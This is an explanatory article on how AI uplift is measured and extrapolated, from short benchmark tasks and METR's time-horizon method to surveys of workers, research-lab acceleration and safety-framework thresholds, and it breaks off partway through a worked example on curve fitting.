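# Extrapolating AI uplift from short tasks to whole jobs and research programs

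## What has to be extrapolated, and in what steps

Uplift is the factor by which access to artificial intelligence (AI) increases what a person or group gets done. A programmer who does twice as much work in a week with an AI tool as without one has an uplift of 2. On short, well-specified tasks, researchers can measure uplift quite directly by timing people and checking their results. But companies, governments and forecasters most want to know how much more a whole research team accomplishes with AI, whether AI is already speeding up AI development, and when it might do that research without people. No experiment settles these questions, because no laboratory can be compared with an identical one that works without AI. The answers are instead extrapolated from short tasks to long ones, from tasks to people, and from people to organisations.

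The estimate of uplift can change a good deal from one step to the next. Early in 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported doing tasks 3 times faster with AI. When the same people were asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suspects that part of the gap comes from people taking on extra tasks that AI has made easier but that matter less. Both figures describe individual workers, so estimating the uplift for a whole laboratory requires a further step.

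### Uplift and autonomy

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Its autonomy is the extent to which it can do the task alone. High autonomy does not guarantee high uplift, or vice versa, but people easily confuse the two because both tend to rise as models improve.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figure that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. This figure measures autonomy, and how much uplift that autonomy brings depends largely on the other 54% of tasks. If researchers can spot a failed attempt at a glance, trying the agent first takes almost none of their time and the gain may be large. But if they need an afternoon to find out that a plausible-looking result is wrong, they might have done better to do the task by hand.

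People also get uplift from agents that cannot finish a task alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs steering twice in a day's work may still save a person most of the day.

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, rates each research task on a scale from 0 to 5, which helps distinguish uplift from full automation. At 2, the AI "assists" by speeding up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and the person supervises, corrects and approves. Only 5 means end-to-end work with little or no human involvement. Uplift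 can be substantial from 2 upward, while a forecast of fully automated research is roughly a forecast that research tasks will reach 5.

### What AI research consists of

Epoch AI drew up that scale for a list of over sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company. It modeled the list on O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy by their tasks. O\*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. One of its entries for computer scientists, analyzing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software, covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI sorted the tasks on its list into six phases, which OpenAI has since used to classify the work of its agents. The hours in the last column are invented for an example below.

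| Phase | What it covers | Hours in an invented 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | 3 |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | 5 |
| Build | Code and datasets | 16 |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | 6 |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | 6 |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | 4 |

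Tests of AI cover these phases unevenly. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe that current tests concentrate on software engineering, which sits mostly under Build, and neglect tasks such as generating research ideas and choosing among them. Use is uneven too. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category of agent work at OpenAI in January 2026. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents produced. Extrapolating from coding to research as a whole therefore uses one phase as a proxy for the other five.

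### The chain of inference

Getting from a test score to a forecast involves five quantities, each inferred from the one before:

1. Success on a test task: how often an agent completes a set exercise, given how long the exercise would take a skilled person.
2. Time saved on a real task: how much sooner people finish a piece of their own work with the agent's help.
3. Output of a person: how much more one researcher gets done over weeks or months, across all six phases. With computing power held fixed, this is researcher uplift.
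4. Pace of a laboratory: how much faster the whole organisation makes progress. This is research acceleration.
5. Date of automation: when AI does the research with little or no human involvement.

The chain starts with autonomy, moves to uplift and ends with autonomy again. The invented week above shows how each inference can fail. The researcher runs two experiments a week, and each takes 20 hours of her time, 8 of them coding.

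Suppose an agent passes nearly every eight-hour coding exercise in a test, finishing each in minutes. A researcher who uses it still spends four hours per experiment explaining the job, reading the agent's code and repairing it. The exercises came with clear instructions and an automatic check, while her code has to fit a large shared codebase with unwritten conventions. The agent halves her coding time, which is a real gain but far smaller than you would expect from the test score. It could also have slowed her down, as AI did for experienced open-source developers in a 2025 trial.

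Halving her coding time raises her output by at most a quarter. An experiment now takes 16 hours of her time instead of 20, so she can fit 2.5 experiments into a 40-hour week instead of 2, an uplift of 1.25, if she has the computing power to run them. If her share of the laboratory's computing power covers only two experiments a week, she still finishes two, and the code is ready earlier but waits in the queue. She can use the eight spare hours to think harder about which two experiments to run, but no one could work out the value of that thinking from the coding time.

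Something similar may be happening across the sciences. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for checking AI output. These are self-reports, and they are compatible with a sizable overall gain. But they suggest that the hours saved overstate that gain, because part of the work has moved to a later stage and remains to be done.

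The step from one person to a laboratory brings a different problem, which is that researchers share computing power. If the researcher does reach 2.5 experiments a week by using computing slots that her colleagues leave unused, a study that gave the tool to her alone would correctly record an uplift of 1.25. But if all hundred researchers in the laboratory had the tool, no one would leave slots unused, and the machines would still run 200 experiments a week, the same number as before. OpenAI similarly says of its own research that a failure at any step can constrain the entire loop, and that computing power is a further limit.

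Extrapolating from individual tasks can also underestimate uplift. OpenAI's staff report that agents are good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with stuck experiments so that it can improve its systems instead. Everyone who depends on those systems benefits, and a study of individual tasks would not capture most of that gain.

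Forecasters get dates wrong when they extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure, which Epoch AI calls "streetlighting". Suppose computing power is plentiful and the researcher's coding time for two experiments halves every year, from 16 hours to 8, then 4, then 2. After three years, the two experiments still take 26 hours of her time, because the other five phases need 24. As long as those phases take that long, her output can't exceed 40/24, or about 1.7 times its starting level. If agents also began to take over design or analysis, that limit would rise, but a forecaster who tracked only coding time would miss the change.

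### Four kinds of evidence

Benchmarks measure success at test tasks, randomized trials mostly measure time saved, surveys provide estimates of a person's output, and usage records show what a whole laboratory is doing. None of these is direct evidence of when automation will happen.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Anyone with access can run the same test on each new model, so scores from different months are comparable. But the choice of tasks is narrow, because much of research takes too much time or money to judge. Chan and colleagues say that benchmarks miss ambiguous objectives, long time spans, coordination across projects and messy feedback. They think raw scores can show that automation is getting closer, but might not show how far off it is. Rapid progress also makes benchmarks less informative, because once models get nearly perfect scores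 on a test, the scores no longer show which model is better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A randomized trial decides by chance which people or tasks get AI. Without randomization, people who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than those who don't, or may save it for the tasks where it works best. With randomization, a difference too large to be luck is the effect of the AI. However, trials are very expensive, and METR expects the cost to rise. Someone has to do the tasks assigned to the group without AI, and the extra effort this takes grows as the tools improve.

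Surveys cost little and are easy to run inside AI companies. They can also ask about things that no one has found a good way to time, such as the value of a month's work. But to report an uplift, respondents have to compare the month they had with an imagined month without AI. People may not do this well. In METR's early-2025 trial, participants' estimates of how much time AI had saved them were far too high.

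Usage records are logs that companies keep of activity such as agent running time, code written and experiments launched. They cover real work on a scale that no trial can match, and they are relatively cheap to collect. But the relation between activity and progress is uncertain. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose during 2026 as agents spread, but so did the computing power available to run them, so the count alone can't show how much of the rise came from agents. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), lists lines of code changed and experiments under "outputs", next to an index of model capability, and only the index measures how good the models have become.

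### What rests on the answer

Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger precautions once their models reach stated thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds is "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Judging whether the company has crossed it requires an estimate of the laboratory's pace, which is open to dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold itself (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Cotra's conclusion rests on METR's November estimate that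 capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. With thresholds like these, a modest error anywhere in the chain of estimates could change whether a company is judged to have crossed one.

Anthropic made such a judgment in its February 2026 risk report, relying in part on a survey of how staff used a model. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the number of people asked and the framing of the questions. It also found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Chan and colleagues point out that policymakers may also have to decide what companies must report and whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and that both decisions require data on how far automation has gone.

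Public forecasts rely on the same chain of extrapolations. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months, and OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, extended the trend in the length of tasks that agents can complete to estimate when "superhuman coders" would arrive, and from there extrapolated to automated research. Epoch AI objects that the tests behind that trend omit much of what researchers do. Fine-tuning a small language model (training it a little further for a particular purpose) is different from coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code and with no clear criterion of success.

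## Choosing what to measure: time saved or value added

How many times faster someone works with AI depends on which tasks you time, because people change what they do once they have it. Someone who gets a tool that makes charts in seconds will make more charts, so a working day with AI contains different tasks from a working day without it. Uplift measured on the tasks from a day without AI therefore differs from uplift measured on the tasks from a day with it, and the value of what the person gets done may have grown by a third factor.

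In a note of May 2026, METR gave each of these figures a name. "Old tasks" are what a person would do on a typical day without AI. "New tasks" are what the same person does on a typical day when AI is available, including any tasks they still do by hand. The definitions are then:

- uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with AI
- uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI ÷ time they take with AI
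- uplift in value = value of a day's work with AI ÷ value of a day's work without AI

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to that note, expresses the time measures as sums over all tasks. Let t be the hours one unit of a task takes without AI and t′ the hours with AI. Let x be the number of units a person does in the old day and x′ the number in the new day. Uplift on old tasks is then Σtx / Σt′x, and uplift on new tasks is Σtx′ / Σt′x′. If V is the value of a day's work, uplift in value is V(x′) / V(x).

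The time measures require only estimates of hours. Measuring uplift in value also requires a way to compare the value of one day's work with another's. Some jobs have a natural unit, such as revenue or the number of papers produced. For other jobs, one can express value as the time it would take to produce equally valuable work without AI. This may be far less than the time needed to do the same work without AI, because different work can be equally valuable.

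### Documents and pull requests

In METR's example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Without AI, each document or pull request takes her an hour, and she does four of each. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

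Her old tasks took eight hours. With AI, the four documents would still take four hours and the four pull requests two, for a total of six hours. Uplift on old tasks is 8/6, a gain of 33%. Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take twelve without it, so uplift on new tasks is 12/8, a gain of 50%.

The gain in value is between 33% and 50%, depending on how well extra pull requests make up for documents she hasn't written. To get an exact figure, METR assumes that the value of her day is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. Under this formula, both kinds of work matter, and she does best by splitting her time evenly. Value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, a gain of 41%.

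Which figure you report makes little difference in this case, but it matters a lot in METR's more extreme example. There, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. In a day, the engineer writes four documents and four fifths of a pull request without AI, and four of each with it.

Her old tasks would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of 8, a gain of 67%. Her new tasks would take 24 hours without AI instead of 8, a gain of 200%. By the same formula, the value of her day rises from 1.79 to 4, a gain of 124%. The table also includes a third case, computed the same way, in which pull requests become fifty times faster.

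| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 50 times | 1.96 | 7.07 | 25.5 |

Uplift on old tasks cannot reach 2 in this example, because documents took up half of the old day and AI doesn't speed them up. Uplift on new tasks grows without limit as agents improve, so knowing which measure a reported uplift refers to becomes more important.

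### Why value lies between the time measures

With AI, the engineer in the first example finishes her old day's work in six hours. She could spend the other two on more of the same, which would give her a third more documents, pull requests and value. She gets even more value by shifting towards pull requests, since they now take little time. She could always have scaled up the old mix instead, so her uplift in value can't be lower than her uplift on old tasks.

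A similar argument gives the upper limit. The new day's work would take twelve hours without AI, so in eight hours she could have done two thirds of it and produced two thirds of the value, or 3.77. Before AI she chose to produce four documents and four pull requests instead, because that was worth more to her (4). The old day was therefore worth at least two thirds of the new one, so her uplift in value can't be higher than 1.5. Without AI, she could match the new day's value in 11.3 hours rather than 12 by writing more documents and fewer pull requests.

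Economists know these inequalities from the theory of price indices. To measure how much the cost of living has fallen, a statistical office can compare the cost of last year's shopping basket at both years' prices, or do the same with this year's basket. Last year's basket understates the gain because it leaves out the benefit of switching to goods that have become cheap. This year's basket overstates it because it includes goods that people would not have bought at the old prices. A. A. Konüs showed in 1924 that the true change in the cost of living lies between the two results. When the same method is applied to uplift, hours correspond to money, and the time a task takes corresponds to the price of a good.

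### Cadillac tasks

The gap between uplift on new tasks and uplift in value is widest for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks". The analogy comes from Cunningham's 2026 draft *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, which compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota, rather than one that makes all cars cheaper. A driver who would have bought the Toyota now buys the Cadillac. She gains, but by less than the old difference in price, because she was never willing to pay it.

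METR's survey report gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. With her 36 hours of ordinary work, the week's output would have taken 156 hours by hand, so uplift on new tasks is 156/40, or 3.9. Suppose the website is worth about as much to her as six hours of her ordinary work. She is right to build it in four hours, but she would never have spent 120 on it. Her week is worth 42 hours of her old work instead of 40, so uplift in value is 1.05.

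Cunningham and Whitfill's *Formal Uplift* describes how one of the two economists began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once the model Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Months of work had shrunk to minutes, which can feel like a huge gain in productivity. Cunningham and Whitfill judge the gain in value to be modest, because he had done almost no personal software development before, so the apps can't have been worth much to him relative to the time they would once have taken.

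That argument has a limit, because a task someone never did before AI could still have been worth a lot, even if it was worth less than the effort it required. A three-month project that nobody started might have been worth two months of work, so an agent that finishes it in a day brings a very large gain. The argument is stronger for the apps because earlier tools had gradually made them easier to build, and he still hadn't thought them worth the effort. Research tasks often have no such history, and it would be a mistake to dismiss an analysis as a Cadillac task merely because nobody had the resources to do it before.

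Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common, and say this may partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times more productive while economic growth remains modest. The explanation can only be partial, because even a real doubling of programmers' output would add little to the whole economy's output.

### When the ordering fails

The ordering holds for someone who knows how much AI helps with each task and divides a fixed working day to get the most value from it. Developers in METR's early-2025 trial misjudged how much AI helped them, which suggests that people often don't know this.

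Suppose the engineer in the first example gets a writing assistant that feels fast but saves her no time, and she now spends seven hours of her day on documents. She writes seven documents and, in the remaining hour, two pull requests. This work would take nine hours without AI, so her uplift on new tasks is 9/8, or 1.13, below her uplift on old tasks of 1.33. By METR's formula, the value of her day falls from 4 to 3.74, even though AI has made none of her tasks slower.

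METR lists other reasons why the ordering might fail. People may spend time on a tool because they expect to benefit later, so a month of learning to direct agents could lower their output now. Employers find it hard to give people incentives to spend their time well. The results also depend on where one task ends and another begins, which is partly arbitrary.

The simple form of the ordering also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. If returns diminish, the ratio of values can fall below even the uplift on old tasks. Suppose twice as much of everything is worth only 41% more. When the engineer goes from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests, the value of her work rises by 19%, which is less than the 33% uplift on old tasks. Measuring value by the time she would have needed to produce equally valuable work without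 AI avoids this problem. That time is 11.3 hours, 41% more than the eight she spent.

Both time measures also miss changes in quality. If AI helps someone write a better report in the same number of hours, uplift is 1 on both old tasks and new tasks, unless whoever is timing the work counts the better report as a different task.

### What 349 technical workers reported

METR's survey of technical workers, which ran from February to April 2026, asked the same people about speed and value. METR received 359 responses and removed ten for poor quality, such as extreme inconsistencies. Of the remaining 349 respondents, 129 were academics or PhD students, 87 were software engineers, 71 were researchers and 48 were founders or managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years but had used coding agents for only 7 months.

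One question concerned speed, meaning how long the respondents' tasks would have taken without AI. Three others concerned value, which the survey defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* printed the wording of these three. They asked:

- how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement
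- how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- what fraction of the value they now deliver respondents could produce if AI tools "became unavailable"

The median uplift was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value. One would expect this gap if the speed question mostly captured uplift on new tasks. METR was surprised that the gap was not larger, since it had expected many cases like the website. On one of the value questions, respondents also estimated that their uplift had been 1.3 times a year earlier and forecast that it would be 2.5 times in March 2027.

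The answers about value aren't fully consistent. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they could deliver half as much value without it. METR designed the months and fraction questions to agree in this way, but the answers differed meaningfully, and the fraction question gave the lowest uplift of the three. Diminishing returns would produce a gap in that direction, as in the engineer's 41% and 19%. Respondents may also find such questions hard to answer.

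Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have thought about AI more than most or hold unusual views. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any subgroup. They knew of METR's earlier findings on overestimation, and may have corrected for it or overcorrected. They may also do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff corrected their estimates without overcorrecting, which would mean that everyone else was too optimistic.

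METR also examined the seven people who reported an uplift of 10 or more on at least two of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and in both cases it was confident that they had overstated the gain. It doubted two more because their accounts did not match its sense of what agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this showed more output rather than more valuable output. It had too little information to judge the last two. METR confirmed none of the seven claims, which is a good reason to distrust very high answers, but checking seven people can't show how far off the median is.

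The gap between speed and value is more believable than either figure alone, because the same people answered both kinds of question and unusually enthusiastic respondents would probably give high answers to both. But the survey could have created some of the gap by prompting people to treat speed and value as different things.

One of the Financial Times columnists tried the questions on his own job. He guessed that matching last month's work without AI would have taken an extra week, and that he could deliver about 80% of the value without it. Both answers imply an uplift of about 1.25. But he thought only three of the five extra days had been critical to quality, and readers might not have missed what he did in the other two. Leaving those two out lowers his uplift to 1.15 in a month of 20 working days. His colleague objected that people inside a company can't easily see the value of their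 own work, because it depends on what others do with it.

### Which measure to use

Many published figures for uplift come closest to measuring uplift on new tasks, because researchers usually start from what people do now. Epoch AI used a language model to estimate how many hours an experienced engineer without AI would need to produce the exact code change in a pull request. The estimate includes all those hours even if the engineer would have skipped the change or written a simpler one without AI. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that seven of its technical staff cut the time needed for work they did with Claude Code by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The analyst called this a soft upper bound and thought the true gain in productivity was substantially lower. By contrast, Anthropic started from a list of old tasks when it estimated from chat records that its models raise productivity by about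 17%.

Some figures cover only part of a person's work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 59% of Anthropic staff and 26% of US adults who use AI at work said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI. These answers concern tasks that suit AI, and a fourfold speedup on those tasks is compatible with almost any uplift over a whole week. Counts of output are an even worse measure of value. Kwa (2026) points out that eight times as much code at Anthropic does not mean eight times as much research.

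Time shares can also cause confusion, as Cunningham shows. Suppose AI makes coding five times faster and coding takes up 10% of a 40-hour week. If 10% was the share before AI, four hours of coding shrink to 0.8, and uplift on old tasks is 40/36.8, or 1.09. If 10% is the share now, the four hours of coding would have taken 20 without AI, and uplift on new tasks is 56/40, or 1.4. A survey that measures only how much time people spend coding will therefore give the second figure.

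An experimenter can avoid the effects of switching tasks by giving everyone the same one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The study randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This figure measures the gain from a newer model over an older one on a task the experimenters chose, so it does not show how much more valuable a researcher's week becomes.

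The right measure depends on what will stay the same. If the work is fixed in advance, the right measure is uplift on old tasks. A company with 500 known bugs to fix, for example, wants to know how much sooner it will finish. If people must keep producing what they produce now, the right measure is uplift on new tasks, which shows how many more hours they would need if the AI became unavailable. If people are free to change what they work on, and the question is how much more they accomplish, the right measure is uplift in value. Researcher uplift is uplift in value with computing power held fixed, so an estimate of a laboratory's pace should start from uplift in value.

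When nobody has measured value, uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks are rough lower and upper limits on the uplift in value, provided that people know fairly well where AI helps them. A forecaster can use either limit if the two are close, such as 1.33 and 1.5, but if they are far apart, such as 1.67 and 3, someone has to judge what the extra work was worth. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge this better than the person who did the work.

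## Measuring and reading a time horizon

The chain from a test score to a forecast starts with success on test tasks, which researchers often summarize as a time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. An agent with a two-hour horizon should pass about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones.

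METR introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025. An ordinary benchmark score, such as 63% of questions correct, means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions. Hours of human work are easier to picture, and METR can add longer tasks as agents improve without changing the unit. But a horizon can't be more accurate than the human completion times used to calculate it.

### METR's procedure

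METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score. Most of them come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The January 2026 version of the suite has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

METR then pays people to do the tasks as fast as they can. These contractors are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, found by multiplying the n completion times together and taking the nth root. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is 2 hours 20 minutes. A very slow person affects the geometric mean less. Failed attempts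 are excluded, so a fourth person who gives up after five hours doesn't change the result.

Some tasks have no usable measurement of how long people take, for example because too few people succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of its tasks.

Next, the agent attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results. Alexander Barry's METR note (2026), *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the formula, which one can write as:

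P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half for any β. For a probability of 80%, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of human time.

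METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen tasks then counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, rather than sixteen times. To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly redraws families, tasks and runs at random from its data and refits the curve each time.

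### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts seven unrelated tasks six times each, with the invented results in the second column.

| Human time | Passes in six runs | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 93% |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 84% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 70% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 30% |
| 8 hours | 2 | 16% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 7% |

The best fit has h = 2 hours and β = 1.22. The 50% horizon is therefore 2 hours, and the 80% horizon is 2 × (1/4)^(1/1.22) hours, or a little under 40 minutes.

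The agent did better on the one-hour task than on the half-hour task, and better on the eight-hour task than on the four-hour task. This unevenness, which the curve smooths over, arises because human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for an agent. With only seven tasks, one unusual task could change the result a lot.

### What a horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

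The contractors who set METR's task times start each task with little background, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can take over any two-hour piece of someone's job. If a repair takes a newcomer two hours and the person who maintains the code twenty minutes, METR's method would record something close to two hours. An agent with a two-hour horizon might have an even chance of completing that repair, which would save the maintainer twenty minutes.

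The tasks also cover only part of the paid work people do. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The method may not work well at all in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian point to an earlier METR study of video understanding, which found only a low correlation between human time and AI success. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to mathematical programming problems and treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that benchmark. These horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and problems, and the logistic curve is a convenient shape rather than a theory of how a model's reasoning fails.

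The 50% is an average over tasks of similar length, not the agent's chance of success on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed every run on about a third of the tasks, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. If runs were independent, with the success rates of the fitted curve, about 60% of the pairings of a model with a task would have had all passes or all fails, but 83% did. An agent that fails a task is therefore less likely to succeed on another run than the 50% suggests.

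Finally, long tasks are more than many short tasks in a row. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

Very long horizons are hard to interpret. In the METR note *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), Thomas Kwa observes that all the test tasks are self-contained, while most tasks that take people months require collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that an agent can handle a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with none. Kwa thinks there is currently no right answer as to which, because none of the test tasks involve back-and-forth with a person.

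### From seven months to 3.6

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Kwa, West and colleagues, introduced the measure. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth might have sped up in 2024. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long and grew at a similar pace.

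In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals. The two versions share 155 tasks, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), so this is a weaker check than a comparison using separate tasks would be.

The new version soon ran short of hard tasks. At the start of the year, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026, an interview with one of the method's inventors). Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor and reached about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the point where success falls to half, METR needs tasks that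 the agent often fails, and few of the 228 were still hard enough. When METR added a measurement for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment and colleagues' November 20, 2026 update added a set of tasks called TH2. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR estimates the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some are more open-ended, including judgment tasks on which models remain weaker. The update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

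Longer tasks make it possible to measure stronger agents, but they are harder to time. To have four people attempt a 30-hour task, METR would have to pay for 120 hours of expert work and hope that some attempts succeed. Even in version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest. The time horizons of the strongest models depend most on these long tasks, whose human times are the least certain.

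### Errors in the human times

METR thinks the human times are probably longer than professionals would need in their usual jobs, where they know the background. But dropping the people who fail makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. The person who gave up after five hours would have needed even longer, yet the task's recorded time was still two hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

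Recorded task lengths also contain random errors. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of 4. These errors don't cancel out among the longest tasks, because a disproportionate number of the tasks with the longest recorded times have times that came out too high by chance. An agent that passes an eight-hour task recorded as sixteen hours gets credit for sixteen. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models in particular.

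To estimate the size of the effect, Barry added more random errors to the human times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to what they would be with no errors. This lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by roughly 25 to 40%. The extrapolation is uncertain, and Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for the leading models. A simpler check was to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. Some of those horizons were still above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated times can't fully explain them.

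The doubling time is much less sensitive to error than the horizons are. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in human times as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Overestimating every human time by a factor of two would double every horizon, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's would still be correct.

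An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. Suppose the best horizon goes from 1 hour to 16 hours in 20 months, which is four doublings, or one every five months. If METR's contractors for the hardest tasks were unusually good, a typical professional might need 32 hours for what METR recorded as 16. The true growth would then be five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months. ErnestScribbler raises this possibility but could not test it without more data from METR.

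This robustness is reassuring about estimates of how fast agents are improving. But the level of the time horizon, which is needed to decide whether an agent can yet do a certain kind of task, could be off by a factor of 2 or more.

### Curves, tasks and scoring

The curve METR chose can give surprising results near the top of the range. Suppose a stronger agent attempts the seven invented tasks. It passes every run on tasks of up to two hours, then five of six runs at four hours, four of six at eight hours and three of six at sixteen hours. The fitted 50% horizon is about 14 hours and the 80% horizon is about 6 hours.

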